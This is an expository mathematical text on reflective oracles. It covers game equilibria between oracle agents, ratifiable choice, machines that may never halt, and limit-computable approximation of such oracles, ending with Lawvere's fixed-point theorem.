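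The payoffs in this game are all rational, but its equilibrium has irrational probabilities. A two-player game with rational payoffs always has at least one equilibrium with rational probabilities, because the indifference conditions are linear. Here the main player's payoff depends on the product of two copies' probabilities, which makes the condition quadratic.

For the same machine, Christiano's sampling oracle had to answer 1 with probability 0.618 to match the machine's output probability. The threshold oracle only has to make the machine's output probability equal to 1/2.

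Theorem 5.1 is a special case of the general existence theorem, but Fallenstein and colleagues point out that its proof is more elementary and also constructive. We can therefore use any algorithm that finds Nash equilibria to find an oracle for R. However, an approximate solution may fail the exact condition. If we round x to 0.707, the machine outputs 1 with probability 0.500151, which is above the threshold, so the oracle would have to answer 1 with certainty.

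### Ratifiable choices

Philosophers had studied a related kind of stability in a single agent's choices before reflective oracles were introduced. Richard Jeffrey called it ratifiability, and *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (Skyrms 1990) describes it as an equilibrium concept for individual decisions. In Harper's causal version, an option is ratifiable if, assuming the agent has chosen it, no alternative has higher expected utility.

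Harper's example is Death in Damascus. A traveller can stay in Damascus or go to Aleppo, and Death, who predicts the traveller's choice very well, waits in one of the cities. Meeting Death has utility −100 and escaping has utility 0. Deciding to stay is evidence that Death is in Damascus, which makes Aleppo look better, and deciding to go makes Damascus look better for the same reason. Neither choice is therefore ratifiable, but choosing each city with probability 1/2 is, and it gives an expected utility of −50. Harper assumes that Death can predict the probabilities the traveller uses, but not the outcome of the random choice.

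We can model the traveller and Death as two oracle agents with opposite interests. The game is then Matching Pennies, with Death as the player who wants to match, and the oracle must give both agents a fair coin flip. Harper also considers adding 5 to the utility of staying, whether or not Death comes, because the traveller could visit their mother. The traveller still chooses each city with probability 1/2. In the oracle model, Death must now choose Damascus with probability 0.525, which cancels the added attraction of staying.

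Fallenstein and colleagues compare reflectivity with what James Joyce and Allan Gibbard call self-ratification. An action self-ratifies if it maximises causal expected utility after the agent updates on the evidence of taking it. In Matching Pennies with accurate prediction, choosing heads fails this test, while flipping a coin passes. The reflectivity condition imposes similar constraints on all the players' strategies at once. But it does so by constraining the oracle's answers, and an oracle agent makes one call without testing or reconsidering its own choice.

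In the second step of Harper's rule, the agent chooses the best of the ratifiable options. Harper applies the rule to an example by Skyrms, in which a predictor puts money under three shells. If the predictor expects the agent to choose shell 1, it puts 10 cents there and nothing elsewhere. If it expects shell 2, it puts $10 there and $100 under shell 3. If it expects shell 3, it puts $20 there and $200 under shell 2. Shell 1 is ratifiable, but so is choosing shell 2 with probability 2/3 and shell 3 with probability 1/3, which gains about $73 on average. Harper's rule favours this mixture over shell 1, but the reflectivity condition permits both.

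### Game theory without special players

Classical game theory begins with a list of players. Fallenstein and colleagues object that real players are ordinary physical objects, like rocks or clouds. In their model, an agent has only a description of the world, and other agents are ordinary parts of that world. If several such agents interact, they play a Nash equilibrium. Fallenstein and colleagues therefore present the result as a foundation for classical game theory that does not treat players as special.

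The model achieves this separation. Suppose we replace player 2 in Matching Pennies with a machine that shows heads with probability 0.6 and keep the same definition of player 1. E₁ now outputs 1 with probability 0.6, so player 1 always chooses heads. Player 1's program doesn't have to specify whether the other coin belongs to an agent. The theorem also explains where the randomness in mixed strategies comes from, which the classical theory assumes without explanation.

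This explanation depends on how the players come to know one another's strategies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* describes epistemic game theory as the study of how players' rationality and their beliefs about one another lead to different solution concepts. In the oracle model, the players' predictions are correct because they all consult the same reflective oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical but find it hard to justify. They see no convincing reason for a Bayesian player with a private strategy to play any particular equilibrium strategy, although they show that players can come close to equilibrium by learning over repeated games.

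A coordination game shows why the oracle must be shared. Suppose both players win if their coins match. E₁ then outputs 1 with probability s₂, and E₂ with probability s₁. The reflectivity condition permits three solutions: both always choose heads, both always choose tails, or both choose heads with probability 1/2. If player 1 consults an oracle with the first solution and player 2 consults one with the second, they choose different sides and always lose. Each plays the best reply to their own oracle's prediction, but both predictions are wrong. In Matching Pennies, the players could safely use separate reflective oracles, because the condition has only one solution.

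Even when the agents share an oracle, which equilibrium they play depends on the oracle's answers and is not determined by the theorem. The reflectivity condition permits all three equilibria of the coordination game.

Whether oracle calls are independent also affects which kind of equilibrium results. In a correlated equilibrium, a random device recommends an action to each player, the recommendations may depend on one another, and no player gains by departing from their own recommendation. *A correlated analogue of reflective oracles* describes a version in which a complete set of answers is drawn at random, and each possible answer must be correct given that it has occurred. These distributions correspond to correlated equilibria instead of Nash equilibria. In the coordination game, such an oracle can lead both players to choose heads together half the time and tails together the other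 half, so they always win. With independent calls and the same individual probabilities, they win only half the time.

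## Machines that may never halt, 2015 to 2025

The agents in these games halt after a fixed number of oracle calls, so the basic definition covers them. But a predictor that considers every possible program must also handle programs that may run forever, and the basic definition doesn't constrain the oracle's answers about those. For example, if a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.9 and otherwise loops forever, the oracle may always answer 0 when asked whether the machine outputs 1 with probability greater than 0.1.

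### Two machines that rule out the obvious extension

A machine has a definite probability of outputting 1 even if it sometimes loops, so we could try to apply the original two clauses to every machine. Two machines show that this is impossible:

- S repeats the query (J, 1/2) until the answer is 1, then outputs 1.
- J makes the query (S, 1/2) once and outputs the opposite of the answer.

Let x be the probability that the oracle answers 1 to (J, 1/2). If x is positive, S almost surely outputs 1, so the oracle must always answer 1 about S. J then always outputs 0, which requires x to be 0. If x is 0, S runs forever and outputs 1 with probability 0, so the oracle must always answer 0 about S. J then always outputs 1, which requires x to be 1. The oracle cannot avoid these contradictions by randomising its answer about S, because S outputs 1 with probability 0 or 1, and neither equals the threshold.

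The oracle needs freedom to choose its answer both at ties and on loops. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015), in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (AIXI is an idealised learning agent), consider an oracle with freedom only on loops. It reports a machine's output if the machine halts and may answer either 0 or 1 if the machine loops. The liar machine rules out such an oracle because the machine halts whichever answer it receives, so the freedom on loops never applies.

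### An interval for the cutoff

Fallenstein and colleagues keep the first clause but narrow the second, so that the oracle must answer 0 only if M outputs 0 with probability above 1 − p. Runs that never halt therefore no longer count toward requiring an answer of 0.

The version with a single cutoff requires each machine M to have a number q such that

P(M outputs 1) ≤ q ≤ 1 − P(M outputs 0).

The oracle answers 1 at every threshold below q and 0 at every threshold above q, and it may randomise at q itself.

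Let G be a machine that outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and loops with probability 0.2. Its cutoff may lie anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5. A cutoff of 0.3 is equivalent to counting every unfinished run as a 0, and a cutoff of 0.5 to counting every one as a 1. A cutoff of 0.42 splits the 0.2 probability of looping into 0.12 for output 1 and 0.08 for output 0. A binary search then finds 0.42, as it would for a coin with probability 0.42 of heads, so the answers about G don't show that it can loop.

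An answer of 1 therefore proves less about a machine that may loop than about one that always halts. If the oracle answers 1 at threshold 0.4, then q is at least 0.4, so G outputs 0 with probability at most 0.6. G can still output 1 with probability less than 0.4, and in this example it does.

The new condition also removes the contradiction between S and J. If x is 0, S loops forever, so its own bounds allow any cutoff from 0 to 1. With a cutoff of 1, the oracle always answers 1 to (S, 1/2), J always outputs 0, and x = 0 is correct. But a machine's connections with other machines may rule out cutoffs that its own bounds allow. Here, a cutoff below 1/2 would make J always output 1, which would require x to be 1. The oracle must therefore treat S as outputting 1 at least half the time, although S never outputs anything.

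### Why a pure loop can have any cutoff

The step rules in the existence proof, where eval(M) serves as the cutoff for M, show where the freedom comes from. Suppose a machine Z alternates between two states, A and B, forever. The rule for ordinary steps requires

eval(A) = eval(B) and eval(B) = eval(A).

Any number from 0 to 1 satisfies both equations. The same is true for a machine that never repeats a state, such as one that writes marks on its tape forever. Each state must have the same value as the next, but no final state fixes that value.

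If G loops by entering state A, the rules give

eval(G) = 0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.2 × eval(A) = 0.3 + 0.2 × eval(A).

As eval(A) ranges from 0 to 1, the cutoff for G ranges from 0.3 to 0.5. A cutoff of 0.42 corresponds to a value of 0.6 for the loop.

### From missing probability to a proper distribution

We can predict a sequence with a machine that takes the bits so far, called the history, and outputs the next bit. Each pair of a machine and a history has its own cutoff. Multiplying the probabilities of successive bits gives the probability of a whole string.

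Suppose the machine behaves like G at every history. The probability that its output starts with 1 is 0.3, while the probabilities for 10 and 11 are 0.15 and 0.09, which sum to 0.24. The remaining 0.06 is the probability that the machine outputs a 1 and then loops forever. A distribution like this, in which a string can have more probability than its two one-bit extensions combined, is called a semimeasure. This machine outputs at least ten bits with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.107, and an infinite sequence with probability 0.

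The completion replaces the machine's probabilities at each history with q for a 1 and 1 − q for a 0. These sum to 1, so the completion defines a probability distribution over infinite sequences. With a cutoff of q = 0.42 at every history, completion raises the probability of the string 101 from 0.045 to 0.42 × 0.58 × 0.42, or about 0.102. Completion never lowers the probability of a string, because of the bounds on q.

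We could also obtain a proper distribution by dividing G's two output probabilities by their sum, 0.8. This gives a 1 with probability 0.375, which lies in the permitted interval, but the oracle need not use that value. The division is also undefined for a machine that always loops, because its output probabilities sum to 0. Wyeth and colleagues point out that, with a suitable reflective oracle, the completion of a machine that loops at every history can be any distribution over sequences.

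A machine with access to the oracle can estimate the completed probabilities by running a binary search for q. It can also sample from them. For this, Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor use the coin-flipping procedure from Fallenstein's reply to Christiano. The procedure almost surely halts, after two oracle calls on average. For G with a cutoff of 0.42, it outputs 1 with probability 0.42.

Before completion, G's probabilities are easy to sample by running G, but the oracle does not help to estimate them, because the search finds 0.42 instead of 0.3. Wyeth and colleagues prove that any semimeasure a machine can estimate with the oracle is also one it can sample. The converse holds for proper distributions but not for semimeasures in general. It is also unclear whether following a machine's possible runs still gives computable lower bounds on its output probability when the machine calls a randomising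 oracle. Wyeth and colleagues therefore avoid the term "lower semicomputable with oracle access", which Leike and colleagues had used.

If a distribution ν is already proper and an ordinary program can estimate the probability ν(h) of every string h, then its completion is ν itself, whichever reflective oracle we use. The probability that the next bit after h is 1 is ν(h1)/ν(h), and a machine can sample from it by refining its estimates of both numbers. If ν(h) is 0, the machine may keep refining forever, because it never finds a positive lower bound for the denominator. The oracle then supplies an arbitrary cutoff, but this only affects the continuations of a string that has probability 0.

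Leike and colleagues also claim that a reflective oracle gives a machine the same completion as any other machine that runs it. Their definition does not guarantee this. If a machine Z loops and a second machine simulates it step by step, both loop, and the definition does not relate the oracle's answers about one to its answers about the other. The existence theorem therefore provides a reflective oracle that gives Z a cutoff of 0 and the simulator a cutoff of 1. The completions agree if the second machine samples from Z's completion instead of simulating Z, because it then almost surely halts and its cutoff must equal its output probability.

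### One cutoff or a random limit

The two clauses of the strengthened condition, which Leike and colleagues adopted as the definition in 2016, fix the oracle's answers only at thresholds outside the interval. Inside the interval, the oracle may answer 0, answer 1 or randomise, and its answer at one threshold need not be related to its answer at the next. The clauses therefore do not by themselves require a single cutoff. The table shows answers about G under each definition.

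| Threshold | With a single cutoff at 0.42 | Answers that only the looser definition permits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.35 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.42 | Any answer probability | 1 on 70 percent of calls |
| 0.45 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

Under the looser definition, a binary search still converges, but its limit can be random. For the loop Z, the oracle may answer every query with a fair coin flip. Each answer gives one random binary digit, so the limit is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Two searches disagree about the first digit half the time, and more queries don't reduce this disagreement.

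Leike and colleagues therefore define the completed probability as the expected value of the limit, which is 1/2 for this loop. For G, suppose the oracle answers 0 at threshold 1/2 and flips a fair coin at every threshold strictly between 0.3 and 0.5. The limit can then be any number between 0.3 and 0.5, and its expected value is 8/21, or about 0.381.

A machine can still estimate this expected value. Wyeth and colleagues describe a sampler that draws a random number between 0 and 1, bit by bit, while it runs the binary search. It outputs 1 as soon as the number is certain to lie below the search interval, and 0 as soon as the number is certain to lie above it. The sampler outputs 1 with probability equal to the expected limit. Because it almost surely halts, the oracle's answers about it have a single cutoff, at 0.381 in the example. A second binary search, which queries the oracle about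 the sampler instead of G, finds this cutoff to any precision.

The same trick converts any oracle that satisfies the looser definition into one with single cutoffs. To answer a query about M, the new oracle queries the old one about M's sampler at the same threshold. We also have to redirect M's oracle calls in the same way, so that M behaves as it would with the new oracle. The sampler almost surely halts, so the answers switch at a single number, which lies in M's interval because every possible limit of the search does. For machines with two outputs, the looser definition therefore requires an extra construction but loses no computing power.

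Wyeth and colleagues call an oracle with single cutoffs a step reflective oracle and trace the definition to the 2015 paper by Fallenstein and colleagues. That paper's appendix constructs single cutoffs but states only the two looser clauses, so the attribution fits the proof better than the text. Benya_Fallenstein's January 2015 post had made eval part of the definition and required the oracle's answers to agree with it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also uses single cutoffs.

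Wyeth and colleagues say the looser definition slightly simplifies the proof that computation can approximate a reflective oracle. They still return to single cutoffs, partly because the looser definition is hard to extend beyond two output symbols.

### More than two output symbols

With outputs 0 and 1, a cutoff for 1 also determines the completed probability of 0. With three symbols, a, b and c, the oracle needs a separate cutoff for each, and a query has to specify the symbol as well as the machine and the threshold. Suppose a machine outputs a with probability 0.2, b with 0.3 and c with 0.1, and loops with probability 0.4. If each cutoff only has to satisfy its own bounds, it can count any share of the 0.4 as its own symbol:

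| Symbol | Output probability | Highest cutoff | A consistent choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| b | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| c | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Sum | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1 |

The three lowest cutoffs sum to 0.6 because they leave out the looping runs, and the three highest sum to 1.8 because they count those runs three times. Computing the last cutoff from the other two does not solve the problem, since the highest cutoffs for a and b would leave −0.3 for c.

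Wyeth and colleagues therefore require the cutoffs to sum to 1, so the upper bounds follow from the lower ones. In the example, the cutoffs for b and c are at least 0.3 and 0.1, so the cutoff for a is at most 0.6.

The existence proof builds this requirement into the space of tables. The value of eval for a machine is now a list of probabilities, one for each symbol, that sum to 1. The set of all such lists is a simplex, which for three symbols is a triangle with corners (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1).

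The step rules always give a point in the triangle. A machine that halts with output a gets the first corner, and an ordinary step copies a point of the triangle. A coin flip or an oracle call averages two points, which gives a point on the line segment between them. If a machine halts without a valid output, any point of the triangle is allowed. The triangle is compact and convex, so the Kakutani–Fan theorem applies as before. A pure loop can have any point of the triangle as its value, but its cutoffs still sum to 1.

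The sum of the cutoffs also matters for sampling. Wyeth and colleagues use a sampler that maintains increasing lower bounds on the cutoffs. Whenever the bound for a symbol rises, the sampler labels a new piece of the interval from 0 to 1 with that symbol, and the piece's length equals the increase. The sampler draws a random number from the interval and outputs the label of the piece that contains it. Because the cutoffs sum to 1, the pieces eventually cover almost every number, and the sampler halts with probability 1. If the cutoffs summed to 0.6, it would run forever with probability 0.4.

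Larger alphabets are convenient but not necessary, since we can encode symbols as bits. The forum post *Single-bit reflective oracles are enough* proposes this for environments that return observations to an agent. The machine takes the history and the part of the observation produced so far, and outputs the next bit. If the codes are 0 for a, 10 for b and 11 for c, every way of filling in the missing bits gives a proper distribution over the three symbols.

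### Actions, observations and other types

A game involves machines with different kinds of output. For example, a player's machine may output left or right, while the game's machine outputs win or lose. If all four symbols were in one alphabet, the oracle could complete a player's unfinished run with "win", which is not an action. Separate oracles for actions and results would not solve this, because the player's machine needs to query an oracle about the game's machine, which may itself depend on the player. Each oracle would then have to answer queries about machines that use the other oracle.

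Wyeth and colleagues keep one oracle but divide the symbols into types. The cutoffs for left and right must sum to 1, and so must the cutoffs for win and lose. In the proof, eval assigns each machine one point from each type's simplex. The symbol in a query determines which type the oracle uses, and an output of the wrong type counts as a failure to halt.

Suppose a machine outputs left with probability 0.4, right with 0.3 and win with 0.2, and loops with probability 0.1. For a query about actions, win and looping both count as failures, so the oracle can divide their combined probability of 0.3 between left and right. The cutoff for left then lies between 0.4 and 0.7. For a query about results, left, right and looping count as failures, so the oracle can divide 0.8 between win and lose, and the cutoff for win lies between 0.2 and 1. *New Paper on Reflective Oracles & Grain of Truth Problem*,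 a post announcing the work, lists larger alphabets and explicit types among the new results.

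## Approximating a reflective oracle by computation, 2016 to 2025

The existence proofs for reflective oracles do not show how to calculate even one answer probability. No ordinary program can calculate all the answer probabilities of any reflective oracle, even roughly. But an ordinary program can produce an endless series of finite tables whose entries approach the answer probabilities of some reflective oracle.

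### Why no program can estimate the answers

Suppose that some reflective oracle O were estimable, so that an ordinary program with no oracle could compute each of its answer probabilities to any requested precision. We could then build a machine H that works as follows:

1. Recover H's own description, using the recursion theorem.
2. Run the program to compute x, the oracle's answer probability for the query (H, 1/2), to within 1/3.
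3. Output 0 if the estimate is above 1/2, and 1 otherwise.

H makes no oracle calls, flips no coins and always halts, so x must be 0 or 1. An estimate of x to within 1/3 distinguishes the two, and H makes either answer wrong, as did the earlier machine that could look up x. Therefore, no reflective oracle is estimable. Leike and colleagues state this result without a separate proof, remarking that it follows by an argument like the one they use for halting oracles.

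A program that computed every answer probability with an error below 1/2, such as 0.49, would lead to the same contradiction.

A randomised program without an oracle could not exactly reproduce O's answer probabilities either. Suppose such a program almost surely halted on every query and output 1 with the same probability as O. We could follow more and more of its possible runs to compute rising lower bounds on the probabilities of both outputs. These probabilities sum to 1, so the bounds would eventually determine each one to any precision, and O would be estimable after all.

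The proof uses only the oracle's answer about an ordinary deterministic machine. The forum post *The consistent guessing problem is easier than the halting* discusses a problem of this kind, the consistent guessing problem, which Scott Aaronson named. A solver is given a machine that outputs true, outputs false, or runs forever. It must return the machine's output if there is one, and otherwise it must still return true or false, but either is allowed. No program can do this for every machine. Under the definition that covers machines that may never halt, a reflective oracle solves the problem with one query at threshold 1/2, although its guesses about machines that run forever may be random.

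### Approximation without a known error

A number is limit computable if a program can produce a sequence of rational numbers that converges to it. Kusum contrasts this with a computable number, for which the program's nth approximation must also be within 1/2ⁿ of the true value.

For example, take the number that is 1 if a certain program halts and 0 if it runs forever. At stage k, we run the program for k steps and report 1 if it has halted and 0 otherwise. The report changes at most once, so it converges to the right number. But while it is 0, we cannot tell whether it will change later. Leike and colleagues compare such a procedure to an anytime algorithm, which we can stop at any time to get a preliminary answer. The answer is close to the correct one if the procedure has run long enough, but we do not know how long that is.

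In 2016 Leike and colleagues proved that there is a reflective oracle whose answer probabilities are all limit computable by a single program. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), gives the same proof and credits Fallenstein with the original sketch. Wyeth and colleagues later corrected a detail of the construction and extended it to oracles with single cutoffs and to any finite output alphabet.

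### Finite tables

The construction begins with a numbered list of all queries, which a program can generate. A k-partial oracle is a finite table that assigns each of the first k queries a multiple of 1/2ᵏ between 0 and 1. Increasing k by one adds a query and halves the spacing between possible values.

Each level has finitely many tables, since each of the k entries in a level-k table has 2ᵏ + 1 possible values. Level 1 has three tables, whose single entry is 0, 1/2 or 1. (Both papers give the number as two, which does not fit their definition.) Level 2 has 25 tables, level 3 has 729 and level 4 has 83,521. Level 10 has about 1.3 × 10³⁰, so the method is far from practical.

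We cannot simply test whether a finite table is reflective, because a machine may query something outside the table or run for longer than we can wait. Even when neither happens, rounding can make a correct answer wrong, as it did for the machine in the five-player game, which needs an answer probability of exactly 1/√2.

### A truncated run

Leike and colleagues avoid both problems by running each machine in a way that can only underestimate its output probabilities. In the version that Wyeth and colleagues use, a machine runs with a k-partial oracle under these rules:

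- The machine runs for at most k steps.
- If it makes one of the first k queries, and the table's entry is v, it receives the answer 1 with probability v − 1/2ᵏ and the answer 0 with probability 1 − v − 1/2ᵏ. A negative number here counts as 0. With the remaining probability, the run stops without output.
- If it makes any other query, the run stops without output.

At level 3, for instance, an entry of 5/8 gives the answer 1 with probability 1/2 and the answer 0 with probability 1/4, and the run stops with the remaining probability of 1/4.

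Subtracting 1/2ᵏ makes the truncated run's probabilities lower bounds. If a full oracle's answer probabilities for the first k queries are within 1/2ᵏ of the table's entries, then every sequence of answers is at least as likely with that oracle as in the truncated run. The machine is therefore at least as likely to output 1 with the full oracle as in the truncated run, and the same holds for 0.

A table is k-partially reflective if it meets two conditions for each of the first k queries (M, p):

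- If the truncated run of M outputs 1 with probability above p, the entry is 1.
- If the truncated run of M outputs 0 with probability above 1 − p, the entry is 0.

A program can check this in finite time. A run of at most k steps contains at most k coin flips and oracle calls, so it has finitely many possible paths, each with a rational probability. For each output, the program adds up the probabilities of the paths that end in it, then compares the totals with p and 1 − p.

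The machine that needs 1/√2 now passes at level 8 if it finishes within eight steps. The nearest multiple of 1/256 is 181/256. With that entry, the truncated run outputs 1 with probability about 0.490 and 0 with probability about 0.494. Neither probability is above 1/2, so the entry is acceptable.

### The first levels for the liar machine

Let the first query on the list be (L, 1/2), where L is the liar machine, and suppose for simplicity that L finishes in one step. If the entry is v, L's truncated run outputs 1 with probability 1 − v − 1/2ᵏ, because L outputs the opposite of each answer. If this probability exceeded 1/2, the entry would have to be 1, but an entry of 1 makes the probability 0. So the probability is at most 1/2, which means v is at least 1/2 − 1/2ᵏ. The same reasoning for output 0 shows v is at most 1/2 + 1/2ᵏ.

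At every level, this leaves three possible entries:

| Level | Possible entries for the liar | Entries if the search starts with 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1/2, 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 3/8, 1/2, 5/8 | 3/8 |
| 4 | 7/16, 1/2, 9/16 | 7/16 |

The last column also depends on a rule that connects the levels. A table at level k + 1 extends a table at level k if no shared entry differs by more than 1/2ᵏ⁺¹. From 0 at level 1, the entry can therefore rise to at most 1/4 at level 2, then 3/8, and so on. The entries approach 1/2, which is the only answer probability that a reflective oracle can give the liar. They would also approach 1/2 if they started at 1, or if they stayed at 1/2 for a while and then moved away.

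The extension rule limits how far an entry can ever move. After level k, its remaining changes can add up to at most

1/2ᵏ⁺¹ + 1/2ᵏ⁺² + … = 1/2ᵏ.

This is exactly the safety margin in the truncated run.

### Searching with backtracking

The algorithm starts with a table at level 1, looks for a partially reflective table at level 2 that extends it, then looks for one at level 3 that extends the level 2 table, and so on. If no such extension exists, it goes back a level and tries another table.

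The search may have to return to an earlier level, as it does for a slower version of the liar L. Suppose L needs three steps to finish and the search tries small entries first. At level 1, the search chooses 0 for L's entry. At level 2, the truncated run still stops before L outputs anything, so the entry can stay at 0. At level 3, L finishes and its entry must be 3/8, 1/2 or 5/8, but an entry of 0 can rise to at most 1/8. After trying every other way to fill in the table, the search returns to level 2 and changes L's entry to 1/4, which can then rise to 3/8.

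Other machines can force a change at the first level. Suppose the first query is whether C, the coin that lands heads 30 percent of the time, outputs 1 with probability above 0.2. Once C has time to finish, the entry must be exactly 1. An entry that starts at 0 or 1/2 cannot reach 1 at any finite level, so the search eventually abandons both starting values.

The search never runs out of tables, because the 2015 existence theorem guarantees that a reflective oracle O exists. For each k, rounding O's answers to the first k queries to the nearest multiple of 1/2ᵏ gives a table. If a truncated run with this table outputs 1 with probability above p, then so does the machine when it runs with O. O must therefore answer 1 with certainty, and rounding leaves the entry at 1. The same argument covers output 0, so every table is partially reflective. Each table also extends the one before it, because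 rounding moves an entry by at most half the spacing, so two successive roundings of the same number differ by at most 1/2ᵏ⁺¹.

There is therefore at least one endless series of acceptable tables. The algorithm has no access to O and may settle on a different series, but the proof requires only that acceptable tables never run out. This is the only step that relies on the fixed-point theorem. Leike and colleagues call their existence proof constructive. The algorithm is constructive, but their proof that it never fails starts from an oracle already known to exist.

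The search also changes its table at each level only finitely many times. Each table has only finitely many immediate extensions, so a table without an endless series of extensions has none beyond some finite level. The search examines all of that table's extensions in finite time and moves on. It never abandons a table that has an endless series of extensions. Level 1 has only three tables, so the search's table there eventually stops changing. The table at level 2 then has finitely many alternatives and eventually stops changing too, and so on for every level.

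Wyeth and colleagues add that the tables do not strictly form a tree, because one table can extend several others. For the liar, 3/8 at level 3 can follow either 1/4 or 1/2 at level 2. The algorithm can therefore save work by skipping any table whose extensions it has already fully searched.

### Why the limit is reflective

The search finally settles on a sequence of tables. Each entry changes by smaller and smaller amounts from one table to the next, so it converges, and the limits of all the entries define a full oracle O. Three facts show that O is reflective.

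First, the truncated output probabilities never fall as the level rises. At each new level, the run gains a step and can make one more query. An entry may fall by 1/2ᵏ⁺¹ from level k to level k+1, but the margin used by Wyeth and colleagues shrinks by the same amount, so each answer is at least as likely as before. Leike and colleagues used a margin of only 1/2ᵏ⁺¹ at level k, which covers rounding but is too small to keep the probabilities from falling. If an entry falls from 1/2 at level 1 to 1/4 at level 2, their margins make the probability of answer 1 fall from 1/4 to 1/8. With the larger margins of Wyeth and colleagues, that probability is 0 at both levels.

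Second, the truncated probabilities converge to the machine's output probabilities when it runs with O. They never exceed the output probabilities, because every entry is within 1/2ᵏ of its limit. They also cannot stay below them by a fixed amount. For any n, what the machine does in its first n steps depends on finitely many entries, which converge while the margins shrink to zero. The truncated runs therefore eventually account for almost all the probability of an output within n steps.

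Third, each table is partially reflective. Suppose M outputs 1 with probability above p when it runs with O. From some level on, the truncated probability is also above p, so the entry for (M, p) is 1, and O answers 1 with certainty. The clause for output 0 follows in the same way.

This argument does not require M to halt. If M loops, its truncated runs produce no output at any level, so the two conditions do not constrain M's entries.

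### Single cutoffs and larger alphabets

This freedom allows oracles that have no single cutoff. For a machine that always loops, the 2016 search could settle on the answer 0 at threshold 0.2 and the answer 1 at threshold 0.7. Wyeth and colleagues therefore require that, in each finite table, the entries for a given machine and output symbol never rise as the threshold rises, and that at most one of them lies strictly between 0 and 1. As the levels add more thresholds, the gap between the thresholds with answer 1 and those with answer 0 shrinks to a single cutoff.

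With more than two symbols, the cutoffs must also sum to 1. A finite table gives only a range for each cutoff, so the search checks whether the ranges allow a sum of 1. For each symbol, the lower bound is the highest threshold with the answer 1, or 0 if there is none, and the upper bound is the lowest threshold with the answer 0, or 1 if there is none. The lower bounds must sum to at most 1, and the upper bounds must sum to at least 1.

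The earlier machine with three symbols could have the cutoffs 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. If the table so far covers the thresholds 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, with an entry between 0 and 1 for the tie at 1/2, then the highest thresholds with answer 1 are 1/4, 1/4 and 0, which sum to 1/2. The lowest with answer 0 are 1/2, 3/4 and 1/4, which sum to 3/2, so the table passes. If the oracle instead counted the looping runs three times and used the cutoffs 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5, the highest thresholds with answer 1 would sum to at least 5/4, and the search would reject the table.

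Both sums converge to the sum of the cutoffs, so that sum must be exactly 1. The rest of the proof works as before, starting from the existence theorem for larger alphabets.

### What remains unknown at each stage

On the final series of tables, the error at level k is at most 1/2ᵏ. But a program that runs the search cannot determine whether its current tables belong to that series. Suppose a machine runs for a trillion steps and then outputs 1. Before level one trillion, no truncated run reaches the output, and the search may keep 0 as the entry for threshold 1/2. The correct entry is 1, so the error is as large as possible, and the program cannot detect it from the tables up to that point.

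A better algorithm cannot remove this uncertainty. If a program could compute, for each query, a stage after which the error stayed below 1/3, it could run the search to that stage and report the entry. Machine H could then use the program to contradict the oracle. But a program can compute the answers to any precision when the set of queries is finite, closed and bounded, because those answers form an equilibrium of a finite game.

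A halting oracle would also remove the uncertainty. For any table, a program can search through all its extensions and halt if they run out. The halting oracle reports whether this happens, so we could build the final series without going back. A program with a halting oracle can therefore estimate this reflective oracle's answers. It still can't use them to predict itself, because the answers are about machines that use the reflective oracle, not the halting oracle.

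### Reflective oracles and the halting problem

The reverse is not possible in general, since Leike and colleagues show that no single machine can solve the halting problem with every reflective oracle. Suppose that some machine, given any program and any reflective oracle, reported correctly with probability above 1/2 whether the program halts. Let O be the limit-computable oracle. Querying O about this machine at threshold 1/2 would give the correct report with certainty. A machine with access to O could then use these reports to estimate O's answer probabilities, including the one for a query about itself, and output the opposite of what O's answer indicates. All the answers it used would be certain, so its output would be definite and O would be wrong about it.

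The proof needs the machine to output 0 with probability above 1/2 when the program runs forever, but the published statement only requires it to output 1 with probability below 1/2. A machine that runs the program and outputs 1 if the program halts meets that weaker requirement without any oracle.

The 2016 theorem holds for some reflective oracles but not all. A reflective oracle may assign any cutoffs to a machine that loops on all inputs, so one such oracle assigns a cutoff of 1 on the nth input if the nth program halts, and 0 otherwise. A single query at threshold 1/2 then decides whether the nth program halts. By the argument above, this oracle cannot be limit computable.

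A comment on *The consistent guessing problem is easier than the halting* makes the stronger claim, without proof, that some reflective oracles are "low", meaning that halting questions about machines that use the oracle are no harder than ordinary halting questions. By the low basis theorem, every infinite binary tree that a program can generate has an endless path with this property. The theorem should apply here because a program can generate the acceptable tables, each table has finitely many extensions, and we can encode a choice among finitely many options as a series of binary choices. Level k of any endless path gives a reflective oracle's answers to within 1/2ᵏ. An oracle obtained from a low path would be too weak to solve the halting problem, but no ordinary program could estimate its answers.

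We can obtain a computable oracle by weakening the accuracy requirement. The forum post *resource limited reflective oracles* describes a variant that only has to be accurate about machines that use the same oracle and run for a sufficiently short time. Machine H does not rule out such an oracle if computing the oracle's answer takes longer than the time limit, because the oracle then doesn't have to be accurate about H.

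## Recovering Brouwer's fixed-point theorem from reflective oracles

The proof that reflective oracles exist uses a fixed-point theorem from topology. Conversely, if we assume that reflective oracles exist, we can use a diagonal argument like the one that rules out deterministic oracles to prove Brouwer's theorem, which states that every continuous map from a cube to itself leaves at least one point unchanged.

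### Lawvere's theorem

William Lawvere published a general theorem about diagonal arguments in 1969. *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (Higuchi, 2025) states it in terms of tables. Suppose the rows and columns of a table are both labelled by a set A, and every entry E(a, x) belongs to a set Y. Each row is then a function from A to Y, named by its label a. If every function from A to Y appears as a row, then every function g from Y to itself has a fixed point.

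The proof has three steps:

1. Apply g to every entry on the diagonal. This gives a new function, h(x) = g(E(x, x)).
2. Since every function appears as a row, h is some row a. So E(a, x) = g(E(x, x)) for every x.
3. Set x = a. Then E(a, a) = g(E(a, a)), so E(a, a) is a fixed point of g.

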